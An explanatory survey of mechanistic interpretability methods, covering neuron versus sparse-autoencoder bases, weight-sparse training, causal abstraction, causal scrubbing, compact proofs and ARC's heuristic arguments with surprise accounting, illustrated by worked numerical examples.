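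Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Each graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about Claude until an intervention on Claude itself confirms it. Some confirmations are weak evidence, because the intervention holds the earlier layers at chosen values, which guarantees that those layers agree with the graph. The researchers give most weight to changes in Claude's final output, which the intervention does not fix.

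### Neurons, features or weights

The features in the addition graph come from a second network that researchers trained for the purpose. They went to this trouble because the neurons in early studies seemed unreadable. One neuron in an image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron with several apparently unrelated jobs *polysemantic*, and their usual explanation has been *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Here is how two neurons could represent three concepts:

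| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 1 |
| violin | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 is active for both cats and violins, so it looks meaningless by itself. But each concept has its own direction in the space of activations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns a large dictionary of these directions and rewrites any set of activations as a sum of a few of them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) showed that sparse autoencoders can extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a production-scale model.

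As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder is committed to the theory that features are directions and that few are active at once. For example, if both neurons have the value 1, the picture could show a violin or a cat sitting on a car. A sparse autoencoder will represent this as a violin, because that takes one dictionary entry instead of two. Researchers can also decompose the same activations using different dictionaries, and a circuit built from one of them may partly reflect that choice.

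In 2026 several groups argued that neurons had been interpretable all along. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and traced circuits in them directly. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further and rejected superposition as the explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons. Cammarata had helped to find the original evidence for superposition, a circuit in which an image model seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata re-examined that circuit and found that no later part of the network recovered the car feature from that combination of neurons.

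Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many jobs that look unrelated developed from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The audit is preliminary, and Cammarata says the percentages depend on how one counts weak activations and what one treats as a single job. The result for InceptionV1, an older image model, depends less on such choices. Almost no neurons in its last layer were interpretable originally, but 99% to 100% were after improvements to the architecture that kept the same size and training data.

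In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to mentions of John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also to mentions of the Gospel writer John. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". This shared effect links two inputs that otherwise seem unrelated. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled. Facts were still spread across neurons, since making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, but the neurons involved generally stood for related concepts.

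Descriptions of neurons also pass some predictive tests. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire researchers used AI agents to write a description of each neuron in another Qwen model. Given only the description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Tigges and colleagues grant that some neurons are polysemantic. They also found that most activations have little effect on the model's predictions, since removing the weakest 92.2% for each token raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

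inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected that this last figure comes from a single model and leaves out a group of neurons that is always active. With that group counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. The post then measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their error may rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest model and the largest, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

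Goodfire's evidence is mostly about whether a person can say what a given neuron does, while inneratom-ai's is about how many neurons contribute to one prediction. Both can be right, but nobody can follow 286,000 readable parts at once. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that researchers wanted interpretability largely to anticipate problems in unexpected situations. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail in those situations.

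Other researchers propose taking apart the weights rather than the activations, because a dictionary fitted to activations may pick up patterns in the data that the network never uses, whereas the weights do not depend on the input. Two methods that Gao and colleagues cite, APD and SPD, split a network's weights into a sum of simple components and look for a split in which few components matter for any given input. A single weight is usually too small a unit to interpret, because in an ordinary model it can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually in models with few connections, but not in ordinary, densely connected ones.

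Neurons are practical to study because they are already part of the model. Researchers do not have to train a dictionary or correct for its errors, and when they intervene on a neuron, they intervene on the model itself. Neurons are therefore a sensible place to start, and researchers who use a learned dictionary should have to show that it reveals something the neurons do not.

### Training a model to be readable

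All these methods analyse a network that has already been trained. Gao and colleagues instead found the string-closing circuit in a network they had trained so that its circuits would be easy to find. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the model to zero. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, so spreading one concept over many neurons has little benefit.

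Across 20 simple Python tasks, a sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted text equally well. Widening the sparse model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it both more capable and easier to understand.

One of these circuits predicted mistakes that its discoverers then confirmed. The task was to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or with two, depending on whether the list sits inside another. The model does not count the open brackets. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose that the threshold is 0.15 and that each open bracket adds 1 to the total before averaging:

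- A flat list with 1 open bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.1, so the model correctly closes one bracket.
- A nested list with 2 open brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, so the model correctly closes two.
- A nested list with 2 open brackets in 40 tokens averages 0.05, so the model wrongly closes only one.

The real model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. The model also closed two brackets on a flat list when the researchers put extra open brackets in a comment before it. Someone testing only the model's outputs might have found these failures, but would have had no particular reason to try long lists or brackets in comments.

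Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse training to produce a frontier model or to fully explain one. They have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. To partly get around these limits, they trained a sparse model together with an existing dense one and with *bridges* that translate between the two sets of activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and passed the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

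### The objection from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the whole approach is mistaken. They say that years of effort have failed to give insight into how AI systems behave, and they blame the assumption that one can explain a complex system from the bottom up. Ayonrinde and Jaburi share some of this concern. They point out that physicists do not know in general whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from those of particle physics. Similarly, a complete list of circuits might be little help to someone who wants to know whether a model will deceive its users.

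The field has produced some insight, despite the charge that it has produced none. The addition graph showed that Claude adds by a different method from the one it describes, and researchers used the bracket circuit to predict errors that nobody had been looking for. But these explanations cover small tasks, and the objection is about what happens as tasks and models grow. Gao and colleagues expect enormous circuits for complex behaviour in capable models, and accept that such models may work in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture is false for the models that people most want to understand.

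Leo Gao, first author of the weight-sparse paper, still defends the aim of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on, and that researchers keep finding simpler circuits that pass stricter tests. The weight-sparse paper suggests two ways to deal with very large circuits. Researchers could have automated systems read them, or they could train a bridged sparse model on one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception. The second option gives up the aim of explaining the whole system, which Kästner and Crook thought safety required. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also retreated, turning to problems with nearer-term practical benefits (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*; Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

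How much the objection matters depends on how precise an explanation has to be. A guarantee that a model will never deceive anyone would have to cover every circuit that could contribute to deception, including undiscovered ones. The vault's owner has a smaller problem and can leave most of the model unexplained.

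## Explaining a model by matching it to a simpler algorithm

When researchers label the parts of a circuit, someone still has to judge whether the labels fit. A third group wants to replace that judgement with a test. They define an explanation as a simple algorithm plus a map from each of its variables to a part of the network. The explanation is right if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

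It is often easy to write a short program that gives the same answers as a network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) warn in *Causal Abstraction* that such a program may be a "just-so" story that has nothing to do with how the network works.

Causal abstraction is the relation that separates a faithful explanation from such a story. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define it as follows. Let *L* be the network, *H* the algorithm, and τ the map that translates the network's internal values into values of the algorithm's variables. Then *H* is a causal abstraction of *L* if, for every input *x* and every intervention *i* on the network,

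τ(*L* run on *x* with *i*) = *H* run on τ(*x*) with τ(*i*).

If the algorithm matches the network, intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms gives the same outcome as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network takes three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and always outputs their sum. The hypothesis is that it first stores *a* + *b* in some part P and then adds *c*. An *interchange intervention* tests this with two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. The experimenter runs the network on the base input but overwrites P with the value it had on the source input. This is activation patching in which the experimenter uses the hypothesised algorithm to predict the output.

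Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6).

1. Run the algorithm on the source. The stored sum is 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but set the stored sum to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12, where it would normally be 6.
3. Run the network on the source and record the value of P.
4. Run the network on the base with P overwritten by the recorded value, and check whether the output is 12.

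If P held only *a*, the network would output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and the hypothesis would fail. But an output of 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. If P held *b* + *c*, the output would be 1 + 11, which is also 12. A second source, (2, 4, 7), separates the possibilities:

| What P holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 9 | 7 |
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 9 |
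| *a* + *c* | 12 | 11 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 12 |

Experimenters therefore try many pairs of inputs and measure the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a score of 1 for every variable indicates that all possible interventions have the same effect in both.

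Even then, P might hold *a* and *b* separately without having added them. Swapping P would transfer both numbers, and the output would match the algorithm on every pair of inputs. To rule this out, the experimenter has to look for a smaller piece of P that controls *a* alone, so that swapping only that piece gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

### Searching for the map

So far in the example, we have assumed that we know where P is. In early work on causal abstraction, researchers had to guess which alignments to test, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges. They could try one group of neurons after another, but this fails if the network spreads a variable over neurons that also have other functions.

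Suppose the adding network has two neurons. The first holds (*a* + *b*) + *c* and the second holds (*a* + *b*) − *c*. The output is the value of the first. The neurons are 6 and 0 on the base input, and 15 and 3 on the source. Replacing the first neuron's base value with its source value gives an output of 15, and doing the same for the second leaves the output at 6. Neither result is the 12 that the hypothesis predicts, so a search over neurons would reject the hypothesis.

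However, the network does store *a* + *b* as half the sum of the two neurons, and *c* as half their difference. If we take the half-sum from the source (9) and keep the half-difference from the base (3), the neurons become 12 and 6, and the output is 12, as the algorithm predicts.

*Distributed alignment search*, which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds such combinations automatically. It rotates the activations into new coordinates, swaps some coordinates between source and base, and rotates back. It then measures how far the network's output is from the algorithm's prediction and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent, the method used to train networks, while keeping the network's weights fixed. In the example, swapping along the first neuron's axis gives 15. Swapping along a direction 30° from that axis gives about 14, and swapping at 45°, the direction of the half-sum, gives exactly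 12.

Geiger and colleagues tried this on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They hypothesised that the network computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. A search through groups of neurons found no map that scored above 60%, where chance is about 50%. The best learned rotation scored 100%. For each learned rotation, they also looked for the closest map that gives each variable its own neurons, and the best of these scored 73%.

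They also checked for the side-by-side problem. In this network, they could not split the stored result for the first pair into information about the individual objects (the attempt scored 51%), so the network stores the relation itself. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by one word, such as "taxi" in place of "car". A variable for whether the first word implies the second scored 100%. But they could split this variable almost perfectly into one part for each word, so at that point the model stored the two words separately and had not yet computed the relation between them.

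### Prices in Alpaca

These models were small or trained for a single task. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a general instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it to say yes if a price lay between two bounds and no otherwise, and it was right 85% of the time. They also extended the search to learn how many coordinates each variable needs, which researchers previously had to find by trial and error.

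They compared four algorithms. All four solve the task perfectly, so the answers alone could not show which one Alpaca was using.

| Variable the algorithm stores | Best accuracy | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 90% | about 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint of the two bounds | 70% | about 60% |
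| The two bounds, as a single interval | 72% | about 60% |

For example, suppose the bounds are $1.30 and $8.55, the base price is $9.50, and the source price is $3.50. The answer for the base is no, because $9.50 is above the upper bound. If Alpaca stores "below the upper bound" as a separate variable, copying that variable's value from the source to the base should change the answer to yes.

The first two algorithms are compatible, since the second only makes explicit a check that the first performs in its final step. The second scores slightly lower, as expected when there are two variables to locate. Neither could be expected to reach 100%, because Alpaca makes mistakes that the algorithms don't. An algorithm that also predicted Alpaca's errors could score higher.

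The map also worked on new prompts, which is more convincing evidence. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation with the bounds fixed at $5.49 and $8.49, and it scored 95% when they tested it unchanged on $2.51 and $5.51. Another map scored 83% after a change from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". These checks matter because the search can find a lot of accidental structure in a large enough network. On an untrained copy with random weights, which could not do the task, the search scored up to 69%, about as good as always giving the most common answer. That score fell to zero on every check with new prompts.

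Later work has made the maps more general and raised doubts about what the scores mean. The general theory in *Causal Abstraction* allows variables to overlap in the same neurons and treats patching, ablation and sparse autoencoders as special cases. The original experiments with distributed alignment search used rotations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) formulates the method with any invertible learned map and reserves some coordinates for activity that does not affect the behaviour. But sufficiently flexible maps can align almost any network with any algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* addresses only whether two networks share an algorithm, without specifying what it is.

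### Replacing everything that should not matter

An interchange intervention usually makes a change that should alter the output in a known way. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a test that instead makes as many changes as possible at once, using only changes that should leave the behaviour intact.

Suppose the hypothesis about the adding network is that P holds *a* + *b*, another part Q holds *c*, and nothing else matters. The input is (1, 2, 3), and the right answer is 6. The experimenter now replaces every activation:

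- P takes its value from another input with the same *a* + *b*, such as (0, 3, 8).
- Q takes its value from another input with the same *c*, such as (7, 7, 3).
- All other parts take their values from a random input, such as (9, 1, 4).

If the hypothesis is right, the output is still 6. If P holds only *a*, and *b* is stored in a part that the hypothesis left out, the output is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4.

In a deeper network, the procedure starts at the output and works backwards, making the same kinds of replacement at each step. The experimenter repeats this for many inputs and measures how much of its performance the network keeps. Redwood Research takes replacement values from other inputs because overwriting a part with zero or an average can put the network into a state it never normally reaches. A value from a random input is typical for that part, and using it removes only the part's connection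 to the current input.

The first test used a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The initial hypothesis was that two attention heads check that the string starts with an open bracket and has equal numbers of open and closed ones, and a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. The researchers then added detail about where these heads get their information. With detail about the first two heads, the model kept 88% of its performance. With detail about the third head instead, it kept 84%, and with both, 72%. In this last test, a single output could combine values from 51 different inputs. Adding detail to the hypothesis allowed more replacements, which exposed more of its mistakes.

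The second test was on *induction*, a language model's ability to continue a pattern it has already seen. If "Dursley" appears early in a text and "Durs" appears later, the model predicts "ley". According to the standard account, one attention head records, at each token, which token came before it. A later head, the induction head, uses these records to find what followed the token "urs" last time, and copies it.

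*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested this account in a two-layer model. Giving the induction heads values from unrelated text raised the model's prediction error from 0.160 to 0.213. A hypothesis's score is the share of this increase that it recovers. The researchers split the account into three claims, about what an induction head searches for, what it matches this against, and what it copies. The claims scored 51%, 79% and 90% when tested separately, but only 35% when tested together.

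The researchers then broadened the explanation to let the head match up to three tokens in a row, let more of the first layer contribute, and include three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. These changes raised the score to 86%. The textbook circuit was therefore part of this model's mechanism, but by this measure it accounted for well under half of it.

It is less clear how good a score of 86% is. On the bracket task, 0% was defined as the error with the labels shuffled at random. A confident model does very badly on shuffled labels, worse than one that hedges every guess, so performance can be poor even when the percentage is respectable. A few months later, one of the method's developers admitted, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and proposed judging explanations by whether they help with some further task, such as constructing inputs that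 fool the model.

Redwood stopped its interpretability research soon afterwards, partly because of these results. The same author later concluded that very faithful explanations are achievable only for toy models. Results from two small models are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. A commenter who applied the test to published explanations of modular addition also found that they held up quite well. The results better support the narrower conclusion that checking an explanation's claims one at a time can make it look much more complete than it is.

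### What each test wrongly accepts

The two tests miss different errors. Interchange intervention accuracy compares only final outputs, so an algorithm can match the network on this test even if it includes steps the network lacks, as long as those steps never affect the answer. Suppose someone adds a variable for "*a* is even" to the three-number algorithm and never uses it. Swapping that variable's value doesn't change the algorithm's output, so any part of the network that doesn't affect the network's output will match it perfectly.

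Causal scrubbing can give a vague hypothesis a high score. If a hypothesis says that every part of the model depends on everything about the input, it permits no replacements, so all of the performance survives. A high score is therefore impressive only if the hypothesis allowed many replacements. The method also cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. If the unbalanced strings in a dataset were exactly the long ones, it could not tell whether a part of the model detects imbalance or length.

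Scrubbing can also miss errors that cancel across inputs, because its score is usually an average. If the replacements make the network worse on some inputs and better on others, the average may not change. Interchange intervention accuracy avoids this because it compares the result of each swap with the simpler algorithm's prediction for that swap.

Both tests can miss parts of the network that cancel each other out. Redwood Research describes models that use a rule of thumb and have other circuits to hold it back where it doesn't apply. Suppose the researchers test only inputs where the rule works, and three parts of the network contribute to the score of the right answer:

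| Part | Contribution |
|---|---|
| The rule of thumb | +5 |
| A second circuit that also finds the answer | +2 |
| A circuit that holds the rule back | −2 |

The rule of thumb adds 5 points to the right answer, a second circuit adds 2, and a third subtracts 2, so the total is 5. If a hypothesis mentions only the rule, the experimenter can replace the other two circuits' values with ones from random inputs, which on average neither help nor hurt the right answer. The total is still 5, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score even though it leaves out two circuits that matter. An interchange intervention on the rule would probably succeed too, because the new answer would get 5 points from the rule while the other two circuits' effects on the old answer would still cancel out.

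Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add whichever true details lower a hypothesis's score the most. Here, the adversary would add the circuit that suppresses the rule, and the total would drop to 3. The hypothesis's defender would have to find the second circuit to recover the lost 2 points.

### What is left to choose

The advantage of this method over labelling the parts of a circuit is that other people can check the claim without sharing the researcher's intuitions. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each circuit, working out by hand what every unit did. Wu and colleagues instead specified in advance how each swap should affect Alpaca's answer under each hypothesis. They could then use the scores to directly compare the hypothesis that the model stores the midpoint of the bounds with the hypothesis that it checks the price against each bound.

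But a person has to propose the algorithm. Distributed alignment search automates the search for where a variable is, but a person must still choose which variables to look for. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* calls the choice of candidates "highly ad hoc", and for complex tasks it is often unclear how to come up with any. People can write down four ways to check a price, but nobody has a comparable list for writing a persuasive essay. A low score is also hard to interpret, since the right algorithm may be missing from the list or the search may have failed to find it in the network.

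The researcher also chooses which maps to allow. For the network that compares pairs of objects, the same algorithm scored at most 73% when each variable had to have its own group of neurons and 100% when the researchers allowed rotations. Rotations seem reasonable because networks spread information across neurons. With more powerful maps, it becomes harder to tell whether the network or the map is doing the computation.

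Finally, the score depends on which inputs are tested. The owner of the vault might propose that her model stores whether the diamond is in place and predicts the picture from that alone. In the toy version, the value that records camera tampering is 0 on every ordinary day, so swapping it between ordinary days changes nothing. If she tests only those days, both methods will give her hypothesis a perfect score. But on the day of the theft, her algorithm predicts an empty vault while the model predicts a diamond.

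## Explaining a behaviour by a formal argument

Someone has to think of an algorithm before anyone can test whether a network matches it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, wants explanations that a computer program can use and, ideally, another program can find, so that no person has to invent or even read them. ARC defines an explanation as a mathematical argument that estimates a behaviour, such as how often the model is right, from the model's weights and the input distribution.

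The most familiar formal argument is a proof. A proof about a network covers every input in the stated distribution, and a computer can check it without relying on anyone's intuitions about what the network's parts mean.

### Proving that a model is accurate

With funding from ARC, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove statements about small transformers, such as "this model is right on at least 95% of inputs", in as few steps as possible. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, they trained 151 models, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

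One way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on all 17 million possible inputs and count the right answers. This requires no understanding of the model and gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Each extra number in the input multiplies the work by more than 64.

Shorter proofs rely on knowing how the model works. Its single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is one smaller, then copies whatever it attends to. If an input contains 20, 21 and two much smaller numbers, 21 gets about 77% of the attention and 20 gets about 23%, so the model outputs 21.

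The head averages what it copies, so a mixture of smaller numbers cannot do more harm than the worst of them alone. To show that the model is right on (5, 40, 12, 30), it is therefore enough to check inputs that keep the largest and last numbers and fill the other positions with a single repeated number, such as (5, 40, 5, 30) and (12, 40, 12, 30). This cuts the work to about 34 million operations, and the resulting proof guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%.

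Even shorter proofs examine the model's parts separately and assume the worst case for each. This can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part adds 10 points to the right answer when the last number is high and nothing when it is low, while another part does the reverse. The total is always 10, but the two worst cases taken separately add up to 0. Gross and colleagues reduced this pessimism by moving whatever depends on the number both parts depend on into one of the two parts before taking the worst cases.

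| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check simplified inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check parts separately, with the correction | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Check parts separately, without it | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs needed more knowledge of the model. Proofs of a given length gave stronger guarantees when that knowledge was more accurate. One shortcut was to assume that attention depends only on the size of each number, and the models that best fitted this assumption tended to get the highest guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade any causal-mechanistic explanation, where a tight bound shows that the explanation is accurate and a short proof shows that it is simple.

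A proof avoids some weaknesses of causal scrubbing, which replaces the activations in the unexplained parts of a network with those from random inputs. The proof in effect assumes the worst possible values for those parts, so a hypothesis cannot score well merely because two omitted circuits cancel out. A vague hypothesis has no advantage either, because it leaves so many cases to check that the proof becomes very long.

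### Why ARC gave up on proof

Assuming the worst case gives a loose bound when there are many small errors. Suppose an argument ignores 100 small effects, each of which changes a score by +1 or −1. If the signs are unrelated, the effects mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 10 in either direction. A proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless it can show that some of the effects cancel.

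Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in a one-layer model. They simplified each of the matrices that determine attention, and each simplification was nearly exact. But the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. If so, a better understanding of the network would not help.

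ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* concludes that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks. A proof has to deal with every way the parts could interact, including ways nobody has reason to expect. In one image model, for example, a curve-detecting neuron feeds a later curve-detecting neuron. To prove that the later neuron works, one would have to rule out an "anti-curve" neuron elsewhere that cancels the signal. Researchers who study circuits assume that no such neuron exists until someone finds one.

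More generally, it is hard to prove that something has no structure. The digits of π look random, and by treating them as random, one can estimate that a tenth of them are 0. ARC notes that mathematicians considered a proof of this out of reach. ARC wants to allow this kind of estimate for neural networks.

### Presuming independence

A *heuristic explanation* assumes that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, and gives a best guess on that basis. Its main rule comes from Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. If nothing is known about how two quantities X and Y are related, the average of their product is presumed to be the product of their averages:

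E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y].

For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. Vaintrob's *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* gives an example. A quarter of whole numbers are divisible by 4 and a sixth are divisible by 6, so the first guess is that 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24 of them are divisible by both. Then someone notices that any number divisible by 4 or by 6 is even. Among even numbers, half are divisible by 4 and a third by 6, so the new guess is that 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 of even numbers are divisible by both. Since half of all whole numbers are even, the revised estimate is 1/12, which is correct.

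Christiano and colleagues' main example is the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. This grows without limit, so the argument predicts infinitely many pairs. But the two conditions are not actually independent. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. Together, all the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

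The same argument predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The argument therefore assigns probability 1 to a false conclusion. Christiano and colleagues accept this. The probabilities in a heuristic argument allow for chance but not for the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection.

Overlooked connections can be much harder to spot than this one. For cubes, the heuristic argument implies that a³ + b³ = c³ almost certainly has solutions in positive whole numbers, with about three expected among numbers up to a million, but in fact it has none. A complicated formula turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are no large ones either. The heuristic argument is right, however,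 to count against Leonhard Euler's 1769 conjecture that three fourth powers never add up to another fourth power. It implies that there are infinitely many exceptions, though very rare ones, and in 1988 Noam Elkies found that exceptions exist.

Such mistakes are easy to make with networks, because their parts share inputs. Christiano and colleagues describe a small logic circuit with three random inputs. Treating the signals entering each gate as independent gives an estimate that the circuit outputs 1 about 47% of the time. The true figure is 25%, because two of the gates share an input. A better argument has to account for the correlation this creates.

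ARC applied this approach to the models that find the largest of four numbers. It estimated the effect of the small errors, whereas Gross and colleagues had to bound it. The estimates came much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proven bounds did, but they are not guarantees, and finding further structure could overturn them.

Sampling does not give a guarantee either, but it is usually more convincing. If a circuit outputs 1 on 1,000 random inputs, it almost certainly does so on most inputs, even if we have overlooked something about how it works. Christiano and colleagues point out, however, that sampling could give the same result for a circuit scrambled beyond recognition. The sample shows that something about the circuit makes it output 1, but not what. Christiano and colleagues want an argument that starts from the cause in the circuit's structure and works forwards to the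 output.

### Counting surprise

Even a valid proof explains very little if it merely records the whole computation. To measure how much an argument explains, ARC uses *surprise accounting*:

total surprise = surprise within the explanation + surprise left in the behaviour once the explanation is given.

The surprise of an event with probability *p* is log₂(1/*p*) bits, so correctly guessing one fair coin toss has a surprise of 1 bit, and guessing ten in a row has 10.

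ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and always outputs "true". The inputs can be set in 256 ways, and without an explanation, each "true" is as surprising as a coin toss that comes up heads.

| What the explanation points out | Bits within it | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is true ¾ of the time | 1 | 106 | 107 |
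| That OR joins two halves, and one is the exact negation of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is the best because it uses the fact that a statement or its negation is always true. It uses 23 bits because it depends on 23 matches between the halves and their connecting gate, any of which could have failed to hold. Checking the 256 inputs one by one would leave nothing unexplained, but each check would be a separate coincidence, so the total would still be 256 bits.

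ARC's *AlgZoo* applies the same accounting to a trained network with 10 parameters. The network reads two numbers, *x* and then *y*, and its task is to identify the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. ARC's researchers also built an ideal version by hand, which shows the method clearly. After reading both numbers, one of its two neurons holds *y* − *x* if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same for *x* − *y*. If *x* = 3 and *y* = 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, and the network correctly picks *x*.

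The trained network approximates this. It picks the first number when *ax* − *by* is negative and the second when it is positive, where *a* and *b* are positive numbers that depend on which of six regions the input falls in. To explain the network's accuracy, the researchers made three sets of checks:

1. They checked whether each of the 10 parameters is positive or negative, and whether each of the four connections between the neurons is larger or smaller than 1. These 14 yes-or-no facts cost 14 bits and establish the form *ax* − *by*.
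2. In four of the regions, they checked which of *a* and *b* is larger, at a cost of 4 bits. For example, if both numbers are positive, *y* is larger than *x*, and *b* is larger than *a*, then *by* must be larger than *ax*, so the network is right.
3. The other two regions contain the near-ties, where *a* and *b* have to be almost equal. They agree to within about 1 part in 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, this costs 11 bits for each region, or 22 in total.

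The total is 40 bits. The explanation also predicts when the network fails. If *a* is 1 + 1/2,048 and *b* is 1, the network gets *x* = 1 and *y* = 1.0002 wrong, because *ax* is about 1.0005. On a graph of *x* against *y*, such mistakes fill two thin wedges beside the line *x* = *y*, with a combined angle of about 1/2,048 radians. The test inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, and a full circle is 2π radians, so the predicted error rate is 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate.

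ARC counts a model as fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. Training searches through many possible settings of the weights. A search that picks out 1 setting in 1,000 does about 10 bits of selection, which accounts for about 10 bits of coincidence. Here training probably had to make *a* and *b* nearly equal to get near-ties right, so about 40 bits of selection is plausible, which would leave no coincidence to explain. But ARC did not measure the amount of selection separately, so the match between surprise and selection is a judgement.

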